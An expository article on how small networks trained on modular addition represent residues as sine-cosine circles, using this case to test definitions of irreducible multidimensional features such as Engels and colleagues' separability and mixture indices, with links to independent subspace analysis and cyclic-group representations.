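# Sine-cosine pairs in modular-arithmetic networks as a test of what counts as an irreducible multidimensional feature

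## How does a small network add numbers on a circle?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the way hours wrap around at 12. With p = 7, the numbers, or residues, are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2. Small neural networks trained on this task tend to place each residue at a point on a circle, usually on several circles at once, and add two residues by adding their angles. Each point has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

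The sine-cosine pair has become a test case in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Many interpretability methods assume that a network stores each property of its input along a single direction. A circle fits that assumption poorly because neither coordinate is much use without the other. Researchers already know from other evidence where the circles are in modular-addition networks, so they can check how a method handles them.

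### Features, directions and dictionaries

A network turns an input into lists of numbers called activations. A list of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, defined as a function from inputs to one or more numbers. How French a sentence is might be a one-number feature, while a position on a circle takes two numbers. A *direction* is a fixed vector in the activation space. A network represents a one-number feature along a direction when it multiplies that vector by the feature's value and adds the result to the activations.

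A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions or subspaces. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but this is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. Superposition also makes single neurons respond to unrelated things, so researchers can't find the feature directions just by looking at individual neurons.

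The usual tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of non-negative weights fᵢ, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, called *atoms*, plus a constant vector. Together the atoms form a dictionary, typically with many more atoms than x has dimensions. In the basic version, training minimises

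‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which drives most weights to zero, so that a few atoms have to account for each input. (The atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by making them longer and the weights smaller.) The number λ sets the trade between the two terms, and some later versions drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active atoms. Either way the unit is the single atom, which switches on or off independently of its neighbours. Nothing in the loss says that two atoms belong together.

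### Adding by rotation

For a whole number k, called the frequency, the *Fourier circle* places residue a at the point (cos 2πka/p, sin 2πka/p). With k = 1, the residues sit around the circle in their ordinary order. With k = 2, each residue sits two places past the previous one. When p is an odd prime, each k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 arranges the residues in a different order on p evenly spaced points, while frequency p − k gives only the mirror image of frequency k. There are therefore 56 different circles for p = 113.

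*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a network uses sine-cosine pairs. With w as the angle 2πk/p, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The embedding, a table that assigns a vector to each input token, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these numbers and combine the products by the angle-addition identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the point for a + b on the same circle.
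3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This step is linear in the two numbers from step 2.
4. The output layer adds these values over a handful of frequencies. The total is the *logit* of c, its score, and the network's prediction is the c with the highest logit.

The wrap-around costs nothing, because going once around the circle changes neither the cosine nor the sine.

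With p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, residue 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975) and residue 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434). The cosine of the sum is 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the sine is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of residue 2, the correct answer. The table lists the logit of every candidate, and its last column shows what each logit would be if the output layer used only the cosine half of step 3.

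| c | cos(2πc/7) | sin(2πc/7) | Logit for 5 + 4 | Cosine half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.782 | 0.623 | −0.139 |
| 2 | −0.223 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.434 | 0.623 | 0.200 |
| 4 | −0.901 | −0.434 | −0.223 | 0.200 |
| 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 | −0.901 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.623 | −0.782 | −0.901 | −0.139 |

With both halves, 2 scores clearly highest. With the cosine half alone, 3 and 4 tie for the highest score, and both are wrong. The sine half alone gives 2 here, but only by coincidence, because it gives 2 for every sum whose sine is positive, including 1 and 3.

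The cosine is the same for a and −a. For p = 7, residues 2 and 5 both have cosine −0.223, so a network that kept only that number would receive identical inputs for 2 + 4 and 5 + 4, whose answers are 6 and 2. Adding more frequencies doesn't help, because cos(wa) = cos(−wa) at every frequency. The sine takes p different values when p is odd, so in principle it identifies the residue. But it puts the residues in a scrambled order (for p = 7, residue 3 falls between 0 and 1), and adding b to a changes sin(wa) by an amount that depends on cos(wa). Adding b rotates the sine-cosine pair, which is a linear map, but in general it isn't a linear map on either coordinate alone. So the case for treating the two coordinates together rests more on what the network has to compute with them than on how much information each carries.

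Step 4 needs several frequencies because a single circle separates neighbouring points poorly when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 14, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 scores −0.990 for the same error, so adding the two waves removes the false peak. An error of 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 on these frequencies, but frequency 52 lowers its total. Direct calculation gives −0.65 for that frequency, though the paper prints −0.56. If five waves at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, an error of 8 about 1.4 and an error of 16 about 2.6.

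### The evidence from one transformer

Those five are the *key frequencies* of the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. It is a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, and was trained on addition modulo 113. Its activation vectors have width 128. Four attention heads, which move information between token positions, feed a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 512 neurons. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those quickly but got most of the rest wrong for roughly 10,000 passes over the data, after which its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to near 100%. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, is why the task attracted attention.

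The circles are visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the embedding, which splits it into waves at 56 frequencies. Only six had appreciable size, and the later layers used five of them. The matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits was close to rank 10, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each of these five key frequencies, and the remainder had under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance of the MLP's output. The multiplications in step 2 happen partly in the attention heads. In two of the four heads, the attention weight is close to a constant plus a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies it by content that carries waves at the same frequency. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were each well described by a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

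Descriptions like these can fit well and still miss what the network relies on, so the ablations are stronger evidence. In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces part of the computation and measures how much worse the network performs. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 4.7 for uniform guessing over 113 answers.

- When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the MLP activations lying along the ten directions, the loss fell by half, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.
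- When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, worse than guessing.
- Deleting every Fourier component of the logits outside the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.
- Replacing the 433 neurons by their quadratic formulas raised it by 3%.

The improvements only reduce a loss that was already tiny. The jump to 5.27 matters more, because it shows that the network cannot solve the task at all using only what lies outside ten of the 512 dimensions. Four further runs from different random starting weights gave similar results. Each ended up with three or four key frequencies, at different values of k, and removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

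Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, confirmed that the public copy of this network solves all 12,769 pairs, then measured how closely its arithmetic follows the ideal. Adding angles is the same as multiplying complex numbers, and ideal complex multiplication turns a very small circle of inputs into a very small circle of outputs. The trained network turns it into an ellipse, with a median ratio of long to short axis between 1.9 and 2.6 depending on the frequency. At frequency 42 it also reverses orientation at about a fifth of the points tested. The test moves inputs off the circle, to points that don't represent any residue, and the distortion had almost no association with how confidently the network answered. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the trigonometry as an exact description of how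 the network gets from the input circle to the output circle.

### A second algorithm on the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza", which some networks trained modulo 59 use. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embedded points. This midpoint equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2, by the sum-to-product identities. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer by identifying that line. This requires only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, whereas the clock requires multiplying the two inputs.

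The clock algorithm produces logits of cos(w(a+b−c)), while the pizza algorithm multiplies that expression by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 2. Zhong and colleagues tested for it in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to a constant. When they restricted the embedding to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network also did worse on pairs that were nearly opposite. Its accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A comparable transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the clock algorithm and reached 100% with three circles.

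The clock and pizza algorithms both start from the same sine-cosine pairs, so they are alike in the way that matters for studying the representation. But Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose embeddings trace lines or more tangled curves, so each network has to be checked for circles.

### Why training produces circles

That circles can solve the task does not explain why training finds them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. For a fixed a, the answer as a function of b is simply b shifted by a. Shifts by different amounts commute, and matrices of this kind share one set of basic patterns that every shift leaves unchanged apart from a constant factor. Those patterns are the Fourier waves. When the initial weights are small, it follows that each frequency inside a neuron grows almost independently of the rest. Write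 û, v̂ and ŵ for the strength of one frequency in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. The equation for the first is approximately

dû/dt = C·ŵ·conj(v̂) − λû

where conj is the complex conjugate, C is a constant and λ is here the strength of weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights during training. The equations for v̂ and ŵ have the same form. Growth depends on a product of strengths and decay on a single one, so a frequency that starts strong pulls further ahead, and one that starts too weak dies out. Weight decay acts as a threshold. In an experiment with 10% of the training labels corrupted, a network without weight decay memorised everything and got none of the unseen pairs right, a small amount of decay brought nearly perfect accuracy, and ten times that amount stopped training from converging.

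He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe this contest between frequencies within each neuron as a lottery. The winner is the frequency that starts with the best combination of size and phase alignment, meaning how well the input and output waves already match. In their trained network with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons carried a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

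*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) gives a different argument for why the network uses so few dimensions. A classifier that only had to keep 97 answers as far apart as possible would spread them over 96 dimensions. The paper shows that, compared with a flat circle, this arrangement improves the loss by a bounded amount but increases the weight penalty by an amount proportional to the number of answers. Above a small amount of weight decay, the total of the two is therefore lower for the circle. In the paper's account, the output weights form a circle first and the embeddings follow.

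These results differ on how many circles there should be, which limits how far they explain Nanda's network. Tan and colleagues analyse a single circle. He and colleagues find every frequency in use, as does an earlier theorem by Morwani and co-authors on the solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, restate this theorem and note that it describes the best solution but not when training reaches it. Nanda's transformer falls in between, with five frequencies, and the proofs concern simpler networks without attention. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, adds that training a lone neuron does not force it onto one frequency. This doesn't conflict with the margin theorem, which assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons. Theory now seems to explain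 why sinusoids are the natural parts for this task, but explains much less well why a given network keeps its particular set.

### What a dictionary method can be checked against

None of the evidence above came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so a learned dictionary cannot have biased it. To find the plane of the circle at frequency k, a researcher multiplies the embedding of each residue a by cos(2πka/p), averages over all residues, and does the same with the sine. The two resulting vectors span the plane. Ablation has shown that the network depends on the key frequencies, and the network can be run on every possible input. A researcher can therefore check whether the atoms of an SAE trained on the same activations span the known planes, split them or miss them. Researchers have also found circles in language models, but there they usually have no independently known planes to compare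 with an SAE's atoms.

Choosing the right transform required knowledge of the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of networks that multiply modulo p, treats addition as fully reverse-engineered and shows how the same analysis can mislead on other tasks. A multiplication network appears to use all frequencies under the Fourier transform suited to addition, but the transform suited to multiplication shows that it uses only a few.

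The features an SAE can find also depend on the layer. In the embedding, each key frequency contributes one circle, which depends on a single residue. The hidden layer contains more, because a neuron that squares cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces the wanted wave in a + b but also waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate that even in the ideal maximum-margin network, only two fifths of the variation in hidden activity depends on the sum alone. An SAE trained on this layer may correctly return atoms for these extra waves.

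This test is easier in one respect than the problem it stands in for. Five circles need ten dimensions, and the embedding has 128, so nothing forces the network to store them in superposition. If a dictionary splits a circle anyway, crowding is a poor explanation. Whether the split is a mistake depends on whether the cosine and sine are two features or two coordinates of one feature. Deciding that requires a definition of an irreducible feature, such as the statistical one that Engels and co-authors proposed.

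## When does a feature count as impossible to split?

Stacking any two one-number features gives a two-number feature, so counting coordinates doesn't show whether a feature can be split. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) proposes a statistical test. It checks whether some choice of axes breaks the distribution of a feature's values over the inputs into simpler parts.

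The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, is that a language model represents everything along one-dimensional lines and that its activations are sparse sums of these representations. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first part. An earlier version of their paper set off a debate about whether to call circles non-linear. They now describe a circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but not *one-dimensionally* linear, because that subspace is a plane.

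### Independent parts and exclusive parts

Their Definition 1 also treats a feature as a function f from inputs to numbers, but f may be defined on only some inputs. The feature is *active* on those inputs. The frequency of each input determines a probability distribution over the feature's values, and the rest of the definition concerns only this distribution.

Definition 2 allows any rotation R (reflections included) and any shift c, and divides the resulting coordinates into two groups:

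Rf + c = (a, b)

The feature is *reducible* if some choice of R and c meets at least one of two conditions.

- It is *separable* if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing a is then no help in guessing b.
- It is a *mixture* if p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a, b), with w strictly between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so a share w of the inputs lies in a lower-dimensional slice, and the remaining inputs lie outside it. (The notation is loose here. On the left p(a, b) covers all inputs, on the right only the remaining ones.)

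An *irreducible* feature is one that no rotation and shift makes separable or a mixture.

The paper's example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place. The two always occur together, but Engels and colleagues treat them as separate facts because they are independent. (On Earth they are only roughly independent, since towns cluster on continents.) A Gaussian distribution in any number of dimensions is also separable, because rotating it to its principal axes makes the coordinates independent. The example of a mixture is a dog's breed, with one axis per breed. A spaniel is 1 on the spaniel axis and 0 on the others. These coordinates are strongly dependent, but only because no dog has two breeds, which is a poor reason to call them one feature. Without the mixture condition, any set of mutually exclusive labels would count as a single large feature.

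Engels and colleagues then rewrite the superposition hypothesis with irreducible features as its units:

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

Here x(t) is the activation vector for input t, and each fᵢ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature that is zero on most inputs. The matrix Vᵢ maps fᵢ into the activation space. For a Fourier circle, Vᵢ has two columns, which span the circle's plane. Two subspaces count as nearly perpendicular if the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other has absolute value at most δ, for some small δ. The older hypothesis uses single vectors instead of matrices. The new hypothesis is stricter because every sum of planes can be written as a sum of lines, but a sum of lines may not group into irreducible pieces.

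Planes take up more room than lines. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces a network can fit still grows exponentially with the width of its activations. In their lower bound, the exponent shrinks with the square of the subspace dimension, but their upper bound is far higher, so we don't know how many fewer planes than lines a network can fit.

A modular-addition network tests only part of this hypothesis, because it has too few circles to require superposition and those circles are active for every residue rather than sparsely.

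### Uncorrelated but dependent

When every residue occurs equally often, the cosine and sine coordinates of a Fourier circle each have mean zero and variance 1/2. Their product also averages zero, because cos(wa)sin(wa) equals half of sin(2wa), which sums to zero over a full set of residues. The two coordinates are therefore uncorrelated, but this does not establish that they are two separate features.

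The sine and cosine are uncorrelated but far from independent, since their squares always add up to 1. With p = 7, a cosine of −0.223 leaves only two of the seven possible sines. Correlation measures only straight-line association, and a circle has none. Because the two variances are equal, every other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane is also uncorrelated. Principal component analysis chooses perpendicular axes by how much the data vary along them, so it cannot single out one pair.

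Under the definition, a continuous circle on which every angle is equally likely is irreducible. Rotating the circle leaves its distribution unchanged, so its coordinates stay dependent after any rotation, and the feature isn't separable. It isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have zero probability.

Residues give only finitely many points on a circle, though, and real activations don't lie exactly on one. For such cases, Engels and colleagues' Definition 3 replaces the yes-or-no conditions with two scores.

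### The separability index

The *separability index* measures how dependent the two groups of coordinates remain under the most favourable rotation:

S(f) = min I(a; b), taken over all rotations

I(a; b) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing a provides about b. It is zero only when a and b are independent. Despite the name, a high separability index means the feature is hard to separate.

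Mutual information equals H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b), where the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to identify a value. For p equally likely residues, this formula gives an exact value.

1. Both coordinates together identify the residue, however the axes turn, so H(a, b) = log₂ p.
2. One coordinate alone also identifies the residue, unless two points have the same value on it. In that case its entropy is lower.
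3. When p is odd, points coincide on an axis only if the axis runs through the centre and one of the points. The other p − 1 points then coincide in pairs, by mirror symmetry. A residue in a pair leaves one bit of doubt, so the entropy of this coordinate is log₂ p − (p − 1)/p.
4. The perpendicular axis doesn't run through any point when p is odd, so its coordinate keeps the full log₂ p bits.

Adding these up gives

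S = log₂ p − (p − 1)/p

which is 2.81 − 0.86 = 1.95 bits for p = 7 and 6.82 − 0.99 = 5.83 bits for p = 113. The original cosine and sine axes already attain the minimum. For p = 7 the seven sines are all different, so the sine determines the cosine, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the cosine, which takes one value once and three values twice. At most other rotations, both coordinates identify the residue and the mutual information is the full 2.81 bits.

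On a continuous circle, the exact mutual information between the sine and cosine is infinite. The cosine narrows the sine to two exact values, and an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to write down. An estimate from data is always finite, and its size depends on how finely the researcher divides the plane.

To estimate the index for two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues subtract the mean and rescale the points so that their root-mean-square distance from the origin is √2. They clip the data to a 6 × 6 square, divide it into 40 × 40 cells, and compute the mutual information from the share of points in each cell. They repeat this for 1,000 rotation angles and keep the lowest value.

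On that scale an ideal circle has radius √2, about 1.41, and each cell is 0.15 wide. With p = 7, the points are far enough apart that the grid should give the exact 1.95 bits. With p = 113, neighbouring points are only 0.08 apart, so many share a cell, and the estimate should be close to the value for a continuous circle. That value, calculated from the length of arc in each cell, is about 2.5 bits, less than half the exact 5.83 bits for p = 113. Using finer cells would raise the continuous-circle value without limit, by about one bit each time the width is halved once the cells are small. Scores can therefore be compared only if they come from the same grid.

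### The ε-mixture index

The other score is the largest share of inputs that fits into a narrow band around a line (or around a plane or hyperplane, for features of more than two dimensions):

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), taken over all v and c

In two dimensions, v and c define a straight line. The band around it extends on each side by ε times the root-mean-square distance of all the points from that line. A high score suggests a mixture. Engels and colleagues run 10,000 steps of gradient descent on v and c to find the band that contains the most points. They start with a blurred edge to the band and gradually sharpen it.

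For ε = 0.1 and a continuous circle of radius 1, a band through the centre extends 0.071 to each side and contains only 4.5% of the circle. The band that contains the most of the circle lies at the rim, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. The band is also wider there, extending 0.113 to each side, because its centre line is further from most of the points. It covers everything more than 0.773 from the centre in one direction, an arc of about 79°, or 22% of the circle.

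So a feature that is strictly not a mixture still scores 22%, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The score drops to 7% with ε = 0.01 and goes to zero as ε does.

Finite sets behave differently, because any finite set of points that aren't all on one line satisfies the strict mixture condition. For p = 7, we can draw a line through any two of the seven points, then rotate and shift the axes so that this line becomes b = 0. Two sevenths of the inputs then lie exactly on the line and the rest lie off it, so the condition holds with w = 2/7. Read literally, Definition 2 therefore makes every feature with finitely many values reducible, including every Fourier circle in a modular-addition network. Only the graded index distinguishes a clean circle from a point cloud with most of its weight on one line.

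The table gives both scores for equally spaced, equally likely points, from direct calculation.

| Points on the circle | Exact separability index (bits) | Fullest band at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.95 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.58 | 25% |
| 113 | 5.83 | 22% |
| Continuous | infinite | 22% |

Twelve points get a lower separability index than seven, although they look more like a circle. When the number of points p is divisible by four, their projections can coincide in pairs on both axes at once, and the formula becomes log₂ p − 2. The ε-mixture index, by contrast, falls steadily down the table, which fits Engels and colleagues' remark that a continuous representation would score lower than a set of separate points.

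Engels and colleagues set no threshold for either score. In trials on synthetic data, they took a band holding 17.84% of the points as a sign that the feature was probably not a mixture, and one holding 25.90% as a sign that it probably was. At ε = 0.1, the value for an ideal continuous circle falls between those two, and the value for a perfect seven-point circle is higher than both. The scores are more useful for ranking candidates than for passing or failing them, and Engels and colleagues use them to rank candidates when they search language models.

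### Independent subspace analysis

Signal-processing researchers had defined irreducible components in much the same way years earlier, in work that Engels and colleagues do not cite. Independent component analysis (ICA) starts with recordings that are each a weighted sum of several hidden sources, such as recordings from microphones that all pick up the same voices. It recovers the sources by looking for axes along which the data are statistically independent. Ordinary ICA assumes each source is a single number. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) extended the model to sources with several dimensions each and applied it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

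Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied a special case of this model to photographs in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*. They cut 16 × 16 pixel patches out of wildlife scenes, reduced each patch to 160 numbers, and looked for 40 subspaces of four dimensions. Coordinates could depend on each other within a subspace but not across subspaces. The four filters in each subspace had about the same orientation and frequency and similar positions, but different phases, meaning their light and dark stripes were shifted relative to each other.

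A sine and a cosine wave of the same frequency also differ only in phase, so these subspaces closely resemble Fourier circles. Hyvärinen and Hoyer kept the length of a patch's projection onto each subspace because it hardly changes when the stripes shift, much like the response of the "complex cells" in the visual cortex. In modular addition, by contrast, the angle encodes the residue, and the length can't distinguish residues because it is constant.

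In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis removed the need to fix the subspace sizes beforehand. He calls a set of random numbers irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. A component is independent if an invertible matrix can split the data into that component and a remainder that is statistically independent of it.

This closely resembles the separable condition of Engels and colleagues, except that it allows any invertible matrix instead of only rotations. For a Fourier circle, the difference has no effect beyond rescaling the axes. Independent coordinates must be uncorrelated, and because the circle varies equally in every direction, only perpendicular axes give uncorrelated coordinates.

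The two definitions disagree when a network stores two independent numbers along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose each number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the directions are 60° apart. The points then fill a slanted parallelogram, which no rotation can turn into a rectangle, so rotation alone cannot make the coordinates independent. The pair is therefore irreducible under the rotation-only test but separable under Theis's definition.

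The older work usually deals with slant by *whitening* the data first, which means stretching and rotating them until all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* uses this step to restrict the search to rotations, then minimises the mutual information between components. Apart from the whitening, this amounts to using the separability index as a training objective. Engels and colleagues instead divide all the points by a single number, which leaves any slant in place.

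Theis also proves a uniqueness theorem. If the data have finite variances and no Gaussian component, they divide into irreducible independent components in only one way, apart from the order of the components and the choice of axes inside each one. Two Gaussians with equal variance stay independent under every rotation, so they have no unique split. Theis extends the theorem to data with Gaussian components by treating all the Gaussian directions as one block. *Independent subspace analysis is unique given irreducibility* (2007) also identifies irreducibility as the key condition. For data that combine a circle with an unrelated source, the theorem determines the circle's plane but not the axes within it. The cosine and sine are convenient coordinates, but any other pair that spans the plane works equally well.

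Theis also tested how methods that assume one-dimensional components handle data containing a larger one. He mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional source and ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix. Two of the algorithms found the correct subspaces but returned their directions in scrambled order, so a further step was needed to group the directions that belonged together.

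In *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz proved that this two-step approach of ordinary ICA followed by grouping works for certain kinds of source, including those with elliptical symmetry and two-dimensional sources that look the same after a quarter turn. A continuous circle has both properties, but a circle of seven points has neither. The method may still work for seven points, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

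Two differences limit how much of this theory carries over to neural networks. It has no mixture condition, so it treats a large set of dog breeds as one irreducible component (leaving aside the sum of the coordinates, which is always 1). It also requires an invertible matrix, so there can't be more source coordinates than data dimensions. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions by definition, so the uniqueness theorem can't guarantee that it has only one correct decomposition.

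### The same points with different uses

The zero in the table is for p = 4, where the residues form a square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). On these axes, knowing the cosine provides one bit of information about the sine. After a 45° rotation, both coordinates are ±0.707 and each combination of signs occurs exactly once. The coordinates are then independent, so the feature is separable. Four is the only number of equally spaced points on a circle for which some rotation makes the coordinates independent.

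A network that adds modulo 4 would still need both coordinates. Adding 1 rotates the square by 90°, which moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x), so each new coordinate depends only on the old value of the other. Addition is a rotation for both the square and the seven-point circle, even though their statistics differ. This exact case does not arise in networks trained with a larger prime p, because each of their circles has p points.

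Whether a feature counts as irreducible also depends on the distribution of inputs, even when the network's weights stay the same. Eight equally spaced points on a circle have a separability index of one bit. If a researcher runs the same network only on the odd residues 1, 3, 5 and 7, the remaining points at frequency 1 form a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the cosine and sine become independent.

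With only three points, the definition cannot distinguish two quite different features. If three breeds of dog each have their own axis, their points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form an equilateral triangle in a plane. The residues modulo 3 form the same triangle on their Fourier circle. Any test that uses only the distribution within the plane must give both features the same score, although the breeds are exclusive labels and the residues can be added by rotation.

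Engels and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They describe their definitions as "purely statistical and not intervention based" and say they had to relax them in practice, which leaves a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. They also drafted an alternative definition based on whether splitting a representation changes the model's answers. They did not make it their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search a model for features without first choosing a task.

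## Does each frequency count as its own feature?

The transformer that adds modulo 113 has five Fourier circles, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and all of them are functions of the same residue. Whether they count as five two-dimensional features or one ten-dimensional feature depends on how we define a feature.

### Every circle determines the residue

When p is prime, each circle has p distinct points, so the position on one circle determines the residue and therefore the position on every other circle. For p = 113, two circles share log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits of mutual information, the maximum possible. Their coordinates are still uncorrelated, because the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over a full set of residues.

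No rotation splits the ten-dimensional feature into two groups of coordinates that meet the independence condition of Engels and colleagues. Suppose one did, and the groups had m and n possible values. Independence would make every combination of values possible, so there would be mn distinct points. There are 113 points, and 113 is prime, so m or n must be 1. One group would then be constant, which is impossible because the points vary along every direction of the ten-dimensional space. The argument works for any feature with a prime number of distinct values, however often each value occurs, as long as the points vary along every direction of its space.

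The separability index, which measures the dependence left under the best rotation, doesn't pick out the circles either. Any split that keeps the circles whole leaves the full 6.82 bits of dependence. Splitting off a single cosine from the other nine coordinates cuts through a circle, yet it leaves only 5.83 bits, because a and −a have the same cosine.

These figures assume exact positions. A network reads its circles with limited precision, and at low precision the circles share much less information. If we record only which quarter of each circle a residue falls in, starting from angle zero, frequencies 14 and 35 share 0.03 bits out of a possible 2. Frequencies 14 and 42 share more, 0.42 bits, because 42 is 3 × 14, so the angle on the second circle is always three times the angle on the first.

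The low-precision figures fit better with how the network uses the circles. The circle at frequency 14 goes round once every 8.07 residues, so it roughly records *a* modulo 8, and the other circles separate residues that lie close together on it. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by McCracken and co-authors that describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones.

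### Composite moduli

When p = 12, the circle at frequency 4 has three points, determined by a modulo 3, and the circle at frequency 3 has four points, determined by a modulo 4. Each of the twelve combinations of these remainders occurs for exactly one residue, so the two circles are independent when all residues are equally likely. The four-dimensional feature made from them is therefore separable.

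In general, the circle at frequency k depends on a modulo n. Here n is p divided by the greatest common divisor of k and p. Two circles that depend on a modulo n and a modulo m share log₂ g bits, where g is the greatest common divisor of n and m. For p = 12, frequencies 2 and 3 share one bit (whether a is odd), and frequencies 1 and 5 share all 3.58 bits. So for networks that run the same algorithm, the independence test may give one feature or several, depending on how the modulus factorises.

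In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many language models. They treat a number's remainder modulo T as what the model may encode, and measure the total strength of all T − 1 waves that repeat every T numbers. For the last digit (T = 10), these nine waves form four circles and a line. The line has period 2 and two of the circles have period 5, so even the remainder modulo 5 can occupy two circles.

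Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier cannot predict the remainder better than chance if this total strength is zero. A high total does not guarantee success, because variation among numbers with the same remainder can obscure the waves. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM had stronger waves at period 10, but a linear classifier could not read the last digit from its embeddings better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A circle in the Fourier spectrum is therefore not enough to show that a usable feature is present. The case for the circles in the modulo-113 network is stronger because it also rests on ablations.

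### What a shift does to a circle

We can also define features by how they change when the input changes. Adding 1 to the residue turns the circle at frequency k by the angle w = 2πk/p:

(x, y) → (x cos w − y sin w, x sin w + y cos w)

Every circle turns within its own plane, so shifts never mix the planes.

In group theory, the shifts 0 to p − 1 form the *cyclic group* of order p. A *representation* of this group assigns a matrix to each shift, so that performing two shifts in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In an *irreducible representation*, the matrices act on a space in which the zero point is the only smaller subspace that every matrix maps to itself. Unlike the definition of an irreducible feature, this definition doesn't depend on the probability of each input.

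Over the real numbers, the irreducible representations of the cyclic group are:

- a line that no shift changes (k = 0);
- a plane that turns by 2πk/p with each step, for every whole k between 0 and p/2;
- if p is even, a line at k = p/2 whose sign flips with each step.

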